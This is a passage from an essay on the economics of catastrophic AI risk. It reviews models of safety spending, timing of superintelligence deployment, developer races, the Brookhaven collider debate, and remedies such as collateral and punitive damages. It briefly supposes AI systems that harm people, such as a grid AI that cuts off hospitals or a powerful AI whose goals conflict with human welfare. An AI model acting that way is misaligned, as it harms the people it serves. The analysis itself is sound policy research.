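In the baseline example, a catastrophe costs people now alive $100 trillion. On the faster curve, a government that serves only them spends about $69 billion on safety and leaves a risk of 0.01 per cent. Suppose future people would lose 99 times as much. The total loss, L, is then $10,000 trillion, and the share the government counts, φ, is 1 per cent. A planner who counts everyone spends only about $46 billion more than the government and leaves a risk of 0.0001 per cent, a hundredth of the government's. The developer that weighs $4 trillion of the harm still leaves a risk of 0.25 per cent, which is 2,500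 times the planner's.

The extra safety is cheap only because each additional $10 billion divides the risk by the same factor. On the slower curve, the planner would spend about $2.8 trillion more than the government and cut the risk only tenfold, from 0.32 to 0.03 per cent.

### What the living would pay for their own sake

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates what people should spend if they care only about themselves. He starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and led Americans to give up about 4 per cent of GDP, the country's total output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and 4 per cent may not have been the right amount.

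He also uses the value that American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for about ten years, after which a one-time risk of extinction either strikes or passes. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

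s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. If the risk is 1 per cent and η is only 0.01, the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of income.

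Jones then solves the model with a version of the faster curve in which spending can remove only part of the risk. In his baseline, the risk starts at 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The table gives his results for the baseline and several variations.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
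|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

These shares are so large partly because Jones assumes that safety is very expensive. In his baseline, the United States would have to spend about $42 trillion to divide the removable risk by e, more than 4,000 times the $10 billion in the example above. If safety is anywhere near as cheap as in that example, a self-interested country should spend far less and would still end up much safer.

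Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. In about 65 per cent, it was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP. Like Shulman and Thornley, Jones concludes that self-interest alone justifies far more spending than there is now.

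The last row of the table adds one future generation, as large as the present one. Jones values each of its members at twice the remaining life of an average living American, who is already about 40. This roughly triples the stake and nearly doubles the spending, but the risk falls only from 0.67 to 0.56 per cent, because no amount of spending can bring it below half a per cent. If much of the risk from AI likewise cannot be removed by spending, counting future people matters less for the safety budget than for the decision whether to build the system at all.

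### How much danger extra wealth can justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, θ, which also describes how much people dislike risk.

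A simplified calculation shows how the highest acceptable risk depends on θ. Suppose a year of life is worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, which is what a v of 180 implies for someone with 40 years left. If AI succeeds, everyone becomes ten times richer for the rest of their lives, and if it fails, everyone dies. With a θ of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and people should accept a risk of up to 34 per cent. The limit falls to 17 per cent with a θ of 2 and 10 per cent with a θ of 3. Making everyone a thousand times richer would raise the limit to 61 per cent with a θ of 1, but only to 18 per cent with a θ of 2, because a tenfold increase already provides nearly all the welfare that extra consumption can add at that θ.

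Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, the limit with a θ of 2 and ten times the wealth would rise from 17 to 58 per cent. The 2024 paper likewise found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a finding Jones describes as surprising.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They compare futures in which AI takes over most important decisions. In the best of these, the AI serves human welfare and the economy grows very fast. In others, humanity dies out, immediately or later. A planner acting for humankind would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, and would frequently choose not to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would reverse that choice only if welfare can rise without limit as people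 get richer, as it does when θ is 1, and even then would pay heavily for safety.

### Whether never existing is a loss

Many writers on extinction think the deaths of people now alive would be only a small part of the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that preventing such catastrophes deserves priority. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a short reader's guide, sums up the reasoning as "The future could be huge, so it matters a lot". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also emphasises the people, potentially trillions, whose existence is at stake.

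In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) roughly estimated that 10¹⁷ people are still to come. This assumes that about 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and that humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left. The estimate is about ten million times the number of people alive today, and it leaves out any settlement of other planets.

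If future losses are ten million times present ones, the planner would spend only about $161 billion more than the world government on the faster curve, but would want to spend about $1,000 trillion, or ten years of world output, on the slower one. So even someone who accepts Kent's count needs to know how much safety costs before drawing conclusions about budgets.

Others reject the count because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but those who never come into existence lose nothing. Kent thinks the loss would fall both on the people who never get to live and on us, who would have no successors, though he concedes that both claims raise difficulties.

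As a test, he suggests comparing a catastrophe that kills everybody with one that kills almost everybody but leaves the planet fit for life. The death tolls are nearly equal, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on future lives.

Kent also points out that British radiation rules gave people living at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now. This supports his view less than it may seem to, because a person-affecting view can also count harm from a future nuclear waste leak. Somebody will probably be living near the waste store in 500 years. Extinction is different because it would leave nobody to protect. But if a catastrophe left survivors in a ruined world, a person-affecting planner would still have reason to count the losses of later generations.

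Discounting gives future people less weight but still counts them. Suppose population and welfare stay constant, one in 40 of the people now alive dies each year, and a planner discounts later years at a rate of ρ. Future people's losses from extinction are then 0.025/ρ times those of people now alive. At 3 per cent, future people lose slightly less than the living. At 1 per cent they lose 2.5 times as much, and they lose 99 times as much only if the rate is about 0.025 per cent.

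The chance that humanity dies out from some other cause works like a discount rate, because it makes future generations less likely to exist. According to Growiec and Prettner, Ord puts the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. If a risk of that size, roughly 0.2 per cent a year, continued forever, future people would have only about 12 times as much to lose as the living, without any other discounting. The future can be millions of times more important than the present only if the risk eventually passes.

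### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), give a reason to think that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it made each year more dangerous. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but not yet rich enough to spend much on reducing them. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth might therefore shorten the dangerous period.

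If a period of extinction risk lasts 200 years, with a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, the total chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 100 years, and the total would fall to 26 per cent even if the yearly chance rose to 0.3 per cent. Doubling the speed of growth lowers the total risk as long as the yearly risk less than doubles.

This works for dangers that build up with time, such as the chance of a nuclear war. But if a dangerous AI system causes a catastrophe when someone first switches it on, switching it on sooner does not avoid the danger and leaves less time for safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. Humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by more than that year adds in risk from other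 dangers.

In the earlier example of a developer choosing when to deploy, safety research reduced the risk at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction and a successful AI would end them, then under Binder's rule the developer should launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.2 per cent. With other numbers, the best level of risk at which to launch can be a few per cent. Binder worries that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk, because each of them will die fairly soon anyway.

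### Launching for the sake of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to everyone now alive. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

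The limit is much lower if people can wait for safety research. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With an r of 0.5, this is 4.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the living should wait 2.9 years.

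But this probably overstates the cost of a short delay. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 per cent so that people live for 40 more years on average. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. For a delay of a few years, the current death rate is the better guide. With that rate, the wait is 5.4 years and the risk at launch is 1.4 per cent.

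A planner who gave overwhelming weight to future generations would follow Binder's rule, wait 9.2 years and launch at a risk of 0.2 per cent. A world government that perfectly served its present citizens would launch at seven times that risk. About 240 million people would die during the planner's additional 3.8 years of waiting, and an earlier launch could save many of them if it succeeded. The lower risk would save, on average, about 94 million people now alive. The extra delay is therefore bad for people now alive, and only the value of future lives can justify it.

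Bostrom's more detailed models add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch and risk aversion. Long waits remain best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because a long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and gains people little if it is very slow. He also expects research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favors building the system quickly and then often pausing before full deployment, usually for some months or a few years.

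Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A developer with no close rival would not face that limit. In a footnote, he warns that a single dominant actor might keep postponing the launch indefinitely, for example if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting. A lone developer could then be too cautious for people who are old or ill.

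Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic wrote that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things, and added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered and was examining one part of a complicated question. If the living care about their descendants, a government that serves them will give some weight to future losses, though probably much less than the planner would.

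### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, newspapers asked whether the machine could destroy the Earth. The main fear was that colliding gold nuclei might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A delay would mostly hurt the physicists, while a disaster would harm everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later.

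The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They argued from theory that it did not exist, and noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival they derived upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life, ranging from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. A second group used the observed rate of exploding stars and arrived at a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

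Both groups at first presented such limits as reassuring in themselves. Kent multiplied them by the world's population, then about 6 billion. That gives 120 expected deaths for a risk of 1 in 50 million and 60,000 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Kent thought no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the risk figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero.

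He based an acceptable limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which in effect capped the yearly risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million. Applying the same standard to 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Including his 10¹⁷ future people lowers the limit by another factor of ten million, to 10⁻²².

Alvaro de Rujula, who led a review panel for the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people. Others told Kent that his limits ignored the benefits of research and would make progress impossible. He partly accepted the point about benefits, but replied that benefits can justify a risk, not make it negligible. Another suggestion was to accept any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answered that nobody is entitled to impose an avoidable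 danger on other people just because an unavoidable natural one exists.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits. The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) relies on the physics and does not attempt to say what risk would be acceptable. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) put the yearly risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹². That upper bound amounts to less than 0.01 expected deaths a year among people now alive, but it is a thousand times Kent's first limit and ten billion times his second.

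Perhaps no calculation can show that a risk is below 10⁻²². Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the true risk in that case would be one in a billion, then the overall risk is about 10⁻¹², however small a number the argument produced.

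The reviewers' independence was also in dispute. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reports the judge Richard Posner's concern that the reviewers had strong motives to make sure the experiments went ahead. Kapusta, a physicist, thought his colleagues would regard the report as fair, because physicists enjoy finding faults in each other's work. But he could see why a lawyer would want a second team to argue that the collider was dangerous.

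One objection to limits as strict as Kent's is that a large enough imagined disaster could forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. A 5 per cent chance of extinction would mean about 410 million expected deaths among people now alive. Only benefits on the scale that Bostrom imagines could justify that risk to the living, and future generations would still have had no say in it.

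## Local and global catastrophes: how the reach of the harm changes the gap

A catastrophe that kills everyone kills the developer too, but the developer would not be among the victims of many smaller disasters. An AI system that goes wrong could ruin hospitals and banks on another continent while the people who built it lose nothing. The internalised share φ therefore depends on who gets hurt as well as on the size of the loss.

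The table gives φ in five cases for two developers from the earlier examples: the firm worth $1 trillion, with 5,000 owners and staff, and the United States acting only for its own people. L covers only people now alive. In one column, the firm pays no compensation and keeps its customers, so its owners and staff suffer only as ordinary residents do. In the next, the firm loses everything it has.

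| Who bears the harm | Total loss (L) | φ of a firm that keeps its business | φ of a firm that loses everything | φ of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | $0.5 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the developer's country | $10 trillion | 0.0015% | 10% | 100% |
| Only foreigners | $10 trillion | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Everyone in the world, equally | $10 trillion | 0.00006% | 10% | 4% |
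| Everyone dies | $82,000 trillion | 0.0013% | 0.0013% | 4% |

The two firm columns agree for extinction because a firm with no surviving customers is worthless, whatever the law says.

The United States would spend money to prevent a worldwide harm, but not one that fell only on foreigners. On the faster risk curve, it would spend $46 billion to reduce the risk of a $10 trillion harm to its own people to 0.1 per cent, the same risk the planner would leave. If the harm fell equally on everyone in the world, it would spend $14 billion and leave a risk of 2.4 per cent. If the harm fell only on foreigners, it would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 10 per cent.

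The contrast is greatest for mass death. A disaster that killed every foreigner and spared every American would cost the planner nearly $79,000 trillion, but a purely self-interested United States would spend nothing to prevent it. If the same disaster killed Americans too, the government would spend about $104 billion to reduce the risk to 3 in a million. No real government is that indifferent to foreign deaths, and the United States would also lose its trade and allies. But φ can still rise as a catastrophe becomes more global.

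There is some evidence that states behave this way. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, repeat the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons, despite the weak treaty against them, because the weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. They also cite the economist Todd Sandler, who noted in 1998 that countries had cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985. They say this is because a larger share of the benefit from cutting sulphur stays in the country that makes the cut.

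However, the 100 per cent in the table for harm at home is an upper limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory that killed more than 100 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet state had put its own citizens at risk by running the laboratory in their city.

### If everyone shared everything equally

When the harm falls equally on everyone, one person's share is about one part in 8 billion. A share this small does not necessarily make a developer reckless.

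If an AI project belonged in equal parts to everyone alive, each owner would get the same share of the benefit, suffer the same share of any catastrophe and pay the same share of the safety bill. Any selfish owner put in charge would then choose the same level of safety as a planner who counts only people alive today. Every term in the owner's calculation is the planner's term divided by 8.2 billion, and dividing all the terms by the same number does not change which choice is best. The same holds for every owner, so in a vote they would all choose that level of safety.

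A real developer differs from that owner because its shares of the benefit, the harm and the safety bill are unequal. Let b again be the developer's share of the benefit, B, and let c be its share of the safety bill. It then maximises

(1 − p(s))bB − p(s)φL − cs.

On the faster curve it stops when the residual risk is

p = c/(k(bB + φL)).

If b, φ and c are equal, they cancel and leave the planner's risk, 1/(k(B + L)).

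The earlier catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Suppose the system is worth $5 trillion to the world if it works. A country that receives 4 per cent of the benefit, bears 4 per cent of the harm and pays 4 per cent of the safety bill leaves the same risk as the planner, 0.0095 per cent. If it has to pay the whole safety bill, it leaves a risk of 0.24 per cent, 25 times as much.

If the country pays only 4 per cent of the safety bill but keeps half the benefit, it leaves a risk of 0.006 per cent, slightly less than the planner would, because it has more to lose. But when money cannot reduce the danger, the same country releases systems too readily, as in the earlier example of a state that keeps half the benefit.

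Future people are a separate source of the gap because they own no part of the project. If they would lose 99 times as much as the living, even the jointly owned project would take about 95 times the risk that a planner acting for everyone, including future people, would accept.

The argument also holds only if the owners are alike. An equal bill in dollars is a heavier burden on a poor owner than on a rich one, and a dying owner might want to release the system sooner than a healthy one would. Still, the argument is a reason to look for the gap where costs and profits are split unequally. A private developer is far from an equal split because it usually pays for its own safety research and may keep a large part of the profit.

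### The most a developer can lose

An individual developer has one life to lose, a firm has its market value and the lives of its people, and a state has its population and their property. Once a disaster is large enough to take all of that, a larger one adds nothing to the developer's own loss.

Suppose a disaster starts in the United States and spreads outward, with each life valued at $10 million. While it kills only Americans, φ, the American share of the world's loss, is 100 per cent. Once it has killed all 340 million of them, the American loss stops growing at $3,400 trillion, but every further million deaths adds $10 trillion to the world's loss. φ falls to about 8 per cent when half the world is dead and to 4 per cent at extinction.

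The American government would prepare for all of these larger disasters in the same way, while the planner would take more care as the possible death toll rose. The $1 trillion firm's precautions would stop increasing at a much lower level of harm, about $1 trillion.

If the disaster starts abroad, φ moves the other way. It is zero until the harm reaches the United States, and then rises towards 4 per cent.

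Tan, whose deployment model supplied the thresholds in the spending section, describes global ruin as an infinite loss. If a lone developer saw its own ruin that way, it would never deploy a system that carried any risk, and there would be no gap to measure. But people accept small risks of death for higher pay or a quicker journey, and governments accept them on their citizens' behalf, so they treat their own losses as large but finite.

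### Where models of a race put the harm

Formal models of AI races make different assumptions about who suffers in a catastrophe, and some of their results depend on these assumptions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) first consider harm to the careless developer alone. Their developers race through a series of rounds, and each can either follow safety procedures or skip them and move v times as fast. A developer that always skips them has some chance of losing everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

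In a short race, where the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way, the developers as a group do better by following safety procedures if the chance of that loss is above 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of a developer who skips the procedures relative to one who follows them. But copying one another leads them to follow the procedures only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3v). If skipping the procedures makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the two limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these limits, the developers skip the procedures even though they would all do better by following them.

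A lone developer in this model would skip the procedures whenever the risk was below 33 per cent. That is also the right choice for society if nobody else is harmed. If outsiders lost 24 times as much as the developer, φ would be 4 per cent and the planner's limit would be about 1.3 per cent.

In a supplement, Han and colleagues let the disaster also take some or all of the careful rival's gains. This makes little difference in a short race, but in a long one it makes carelessness more common. One strategy in the long race is to start out careful and then copy the rival's last move. With the paper's usual costs and benefits, and nobody detecting careless work, this strategy is favoured over carelessness when the risk is above 25 per cent if only the careless developer suffers, but the risk has to be above 50 per cent if both lose everything. The careless developer loses no more than before,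 but its careful rival now loses too, so developers have less reason to copy the careful one.

Han and colleagues conclude that sharing the harm can improve social welfare in long races, because it encourages risks that are beneficial on average. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes the effects on everyone else.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that a disaster hurts every team. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. The enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. Each team's speed is its capability minus its chosen level of safety. The safety level runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that the team's AI works safely.

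When every team can see the others' capabilities, the safety level the leader chooses, S, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake the leader only by dropping its own safety below S − Δ, which would give it a payoff of at most S − Δ, compared with (1 − e)S if it let the leader win. It stays back as long as S is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets S at Δ/e. If e is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a lead of 0.2, and the leader takes no risk with a lead of 0.4 or more.

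A team without rivals would also choose complete safety because, as in Polborn's model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down relative to a rival.

A payoff of 0 for every team only requires the disaster to affect all the firms equally, as Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, although it is usually read as extinction. A disaster from which society recovered could have that effect if governments responded by banning the technology. A local accident could then be as bad for the industry as a global one, even though most of the victims lived in one place. For a lone developer, the threat of a ban works much like the loss of its whole market value.

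Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same payoffs for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They assume that the disaster "affects all states equally", and give a fire in the atmosphere as an example. In all of these models, every victim is also a competitor, so the models cannot represent harm that falls only on bystanders.

### Why a shared disaster restrains a lone developer but not a racing one

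Tan also assumes that a disaster hurts both players equally, and finds that its size then makes no difference to when they deploy. V is again the system's value, I the investment cost, π the chance of alignment and D each player's loss in a catastrophe. If the winner takes the whole prize, the player that deploys first expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player that follows expects

−(1 − π)D.

A player wants to go first when the first expression is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D is in both and cancels, so the condition is that V is greater than I/π.

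That threshold is 1.1 when the investment cost is 1, the chance of alignment is 90 per cent and the loss is 100. If the system is worth 5, going first gives an expected loss of 6.5, which is better than the loss of 10 from letting the rival go first. The threshold would still be 1.1 if the disaster were ten times worse.

A lone developer compares the expected loss of 6.5 with zero, because if it waits, nobody deploys anything. It therefore waits until the system's worth reaches the earlier threshold of 12.2, or 112 if the disaster were ten times worse. Tan gets the same formula for a nuclear first strike, because a country that does not strike survives.

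These equations give very different thresholds depending on who bears the harm. For a lone developer, the other party in the table is a bystander who cannot deploy anything.

| Who suffers the disaster | A racing developer deploys once V reaches | A lone developer deploys once V reaches | A planner for both deploys once V reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the party that deploys | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
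| Both parties equally | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Only the other party | below zero | 1.1 | 12.2 |

A lone developer ignores a disaster only if it would not hurt that developer, but a developer in a race ignores even one that would hurt both sides. If the disaster would hurt only the party that did not deploy, a racing developer would rather deploy a worthless system than wait and be harmed when its rival deploys.

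The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that both players' systems would be equally dangerous. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment depends only on how long safety research has gone on, so going second does not make the disaster less likely. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses how safe its own system will be, and a state that wins with a safer system is less likely to cause a disaster. They find that a higher average cost of disaster makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* has the same result. If a disaster becomes twice as bad while a rival's victory stays as bad as before, e halves and the leader's safety doubles, up to its maximum.

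Tan shows that the size of the disaster also matters again if each player thinks its own system is the safer one, but in the wrong direction, because a worse disaster gives each player more reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has an 89.5 per cent chance, its threshold falls from 1.1 to about 0.6. If the disaster were twice as bad, the threshold would fall to zero. A lone developer cannot justify haste this way, because it has no rival with a riskier system to beat.

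The other assumption is that the rival will deploy if the player waits. According to Tan, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that both sides can hold back if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The study covers players deciding whether to start racing, whereas Tan analyzes a race already under way. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, D no longer cancels completely, and a racing developer begins to behave more like a lone one.

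The difference also affects how developers would respond to a survivable accident. Tan predicts that a "warning shot" would do little to slow a race unless it led to new rules, because a higher estimate of D would not change the threshold in a race. By contrast, a lone developer that raised its estimate of D from 100 to 200 would increase its threshold from 12.2 to 23.3.

### Which AI harms go where

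Harm confined to the developer is probably the least worrying kind, because the developer has a strong reason to avoid it. In the basic model by Han and colleagues, a careless company might lose its product and its investment when a system fails.

Some severe harms could stay within one country. Tan mentions an AI system that balances the load on a power grid by cutting off hospitals. If the grid is in the developer's own country, a state developer would have strong reason to prevent this. A firm would have much less reason, because only a few of the patients would be its own people.

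The harm from an AI system can fall entirely on foreigners even when the system works. Tan assumes that whoever first builds a working system will dominate the other side militarily and economically, but in his planner's sum the losing side gets nothing rather than a loss. If domination cost the losing side H, the planner's threshold would rise by H, while the lone developer's would not change. With an H of 20, the planner would wait until the system was worth 43.3 instead of 23.3. Safety research would not close this part of the gap, because the harm comes from a system that does what its developer wants.

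Worldwide harm rarely falls equally on every country. Tan imagines a trading system that manipulates prices and sets off a global financial crash. The crash would probably hurt countries roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the American φ would be nearer 26 per cent than 4 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, lists accidental escalation of a crisis and uncontrolled spread of the technology among the shared risks. Escalation would most hurt the countries involved in the crisis, which would often include the developer's own.

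A pathogen could spread worldwide from one place. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the influenza virus that spread in 1977 and 1978 probably came from a laboratory, and Tan warns that people could use openly available AI models to make new pathogens. The most extreme possibility is extinction, which in most of these papers results from a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with human welfare.

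A developer often cannot tell beforehand how far a failure would spread. Tan argues that the same fault could cause either a survivable disaster or an existential one. Suppose a failure has a 99 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, all in the United States, and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the failure happens, the expected loss to the world is about $830 trillion, nearly all of it from the risk of extinction. Adding that risk lowers the American φ from 100 to about 5 per cent, even though the country's expected loss more than quadruples and it would take more care. The firm would lose everything in either case, so the risk of extinction adds almost nothing to its expected loss, and its φ falls from 10 to 0.12 per cent.

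## Ways to make a lone developer count more of the harm

The $1 trillion firm would lose everything it has in any large disaster, so increasing the damages it would owe afterwards would not change its behaviour. A government that wants the firm to be more careful has to act before a disaster, while the firm can still pay. A state that runs its own project is harder to influence, because it writes the laws under which anyone could sue or tax it.

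### Collateral the developer can lose without a disaster

Tan proposes that a regulator require a developer to put up money before releasing a system. An independent custodian would hold the money, or a separate legal entity would hold it to back a catastrophe bond. The developer would get it back after deploying the system safely, but would forfeit it for releasing the system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan has the forfeiture happen before any disaster because extinction would leave nobody to pay.

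His equations differ from this description, because they multiply the collateral by the chance of misalignment, as if the developer lost it only when the system failed. If C is the collateral, a developer that deploys first and takes the whole prize then expects

πV − (1 − π)(D + C) − I.

In a two-party race, D again cancels, and the developer deploys once V reaches (I + (1 − π)C)/π. Tan's planner counts both parties' losses, so the collateral C must equal 2D for the developer to wait as long as the planner would.

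A lone developer compares deployment with doing nothing, so its own D still counts and its threshold is

(I + (1 − π)(D + C))/π.

If a disaster costs each of n parties D, a lone developer needs collateral of (n − 1)D, or only D when there are two parties, while a racing developer needs nD. With 25 parties that each lose 100, collateral of 2,400 raises the lone developer's threshold from 12.2 to the planner's 279, while a racing developer would need 2,500. Having no rival therefore lowers the required collateral by one party's loss, which is a small reduction when there are many victims.

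Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D as collateral if D were the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is most useful for disasters that society would survive, and points out that a smaller amount still raises the threshold. But if the developer loses the collateral only when the system fails, posting its own funds does nothing to deter a firm that the failure would bankrupt anyway.

The rule that Tan describes in words works better. If a developer who releases without a certificate is certain to forfeit the money, the collateral only has to equal the expected harm to others. In the example with 25 parties and a 10 per cent risk, the collateral is 240 instead of 2,400. For a 1 per cent risk of a $10 trillion harm, the $1 trillion firm would have to post $90 billion instead of $9 trillion.

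An even smaller loss is enough if the firm can earn the certificate. If the certifier demands the level of safety that the planner would choose against a $10 trillion harm, complying costs the firm $46 billion on the faster risk curve, plus $1 billion for the remaining chance of ruin. The firm's own preferred level costs $33 billion in total, so it would comply if refusing meant a certain loss of more than $14 billion. For a $1,000 trillion harm, that loss would have to exceed about $59 billion. A firm that could never pay for the damage can therefore still afford to meet the planner's standard, but the certifier has the difficult task of judging whether the system is that safe.

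Tan worries that a racing developer might willingly forfeit its collateral because losing the race would be worse for it. A lone developer has no rivals to race, so it doesn't have this reason to forfeit.

His other remedy is to make the winner share the prize, which a treaty or a "windfall clause" could require. If the developer gives away a fraction S of the prize, a lone developer's threshold becomes

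(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Giving away a share S of the benefit makes a lone developer slower to release a system, because it brings the developer's share of the benefit closer to its share of the harm, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. In the two-party example, an S of 48 per cent raises the developer's figure from 12.2 to the planner's 23.3, and the same share also corrects a race. With 25 parties, the lone developer would have to give away about 96 per cent. Giving away benefit doesn't make the developer spend more on safety, and it reduces the developer's stake in a system that works.

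### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging developers for catastrophes that have not happened. If an AI system caused an accident small enough for a court to deal with, the court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same kind of failure might have caused.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and the $1 trillion firm can expect 100 near misses for every catastrophe. Outsiders would lose $9 trillion, so the court adds a hundredth of that, $90 billion, to the firm's bill for each near miss. If precautions reduce near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, the firm's expected cost equals the world's. On the faster curve, the firm then spends $46 billion instead of $23 billion and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 0.1 per cent,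 as the planner would.

The method fails if near misses are too rare. Each award stays within the firm's $1 trillion only if there are at least nine near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, about 1,000 for every $1,000 trillion catastrophe and about 82,000 for every extinction. Weil agrees, in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, that his framework would not work well if developers expected few warning shots.

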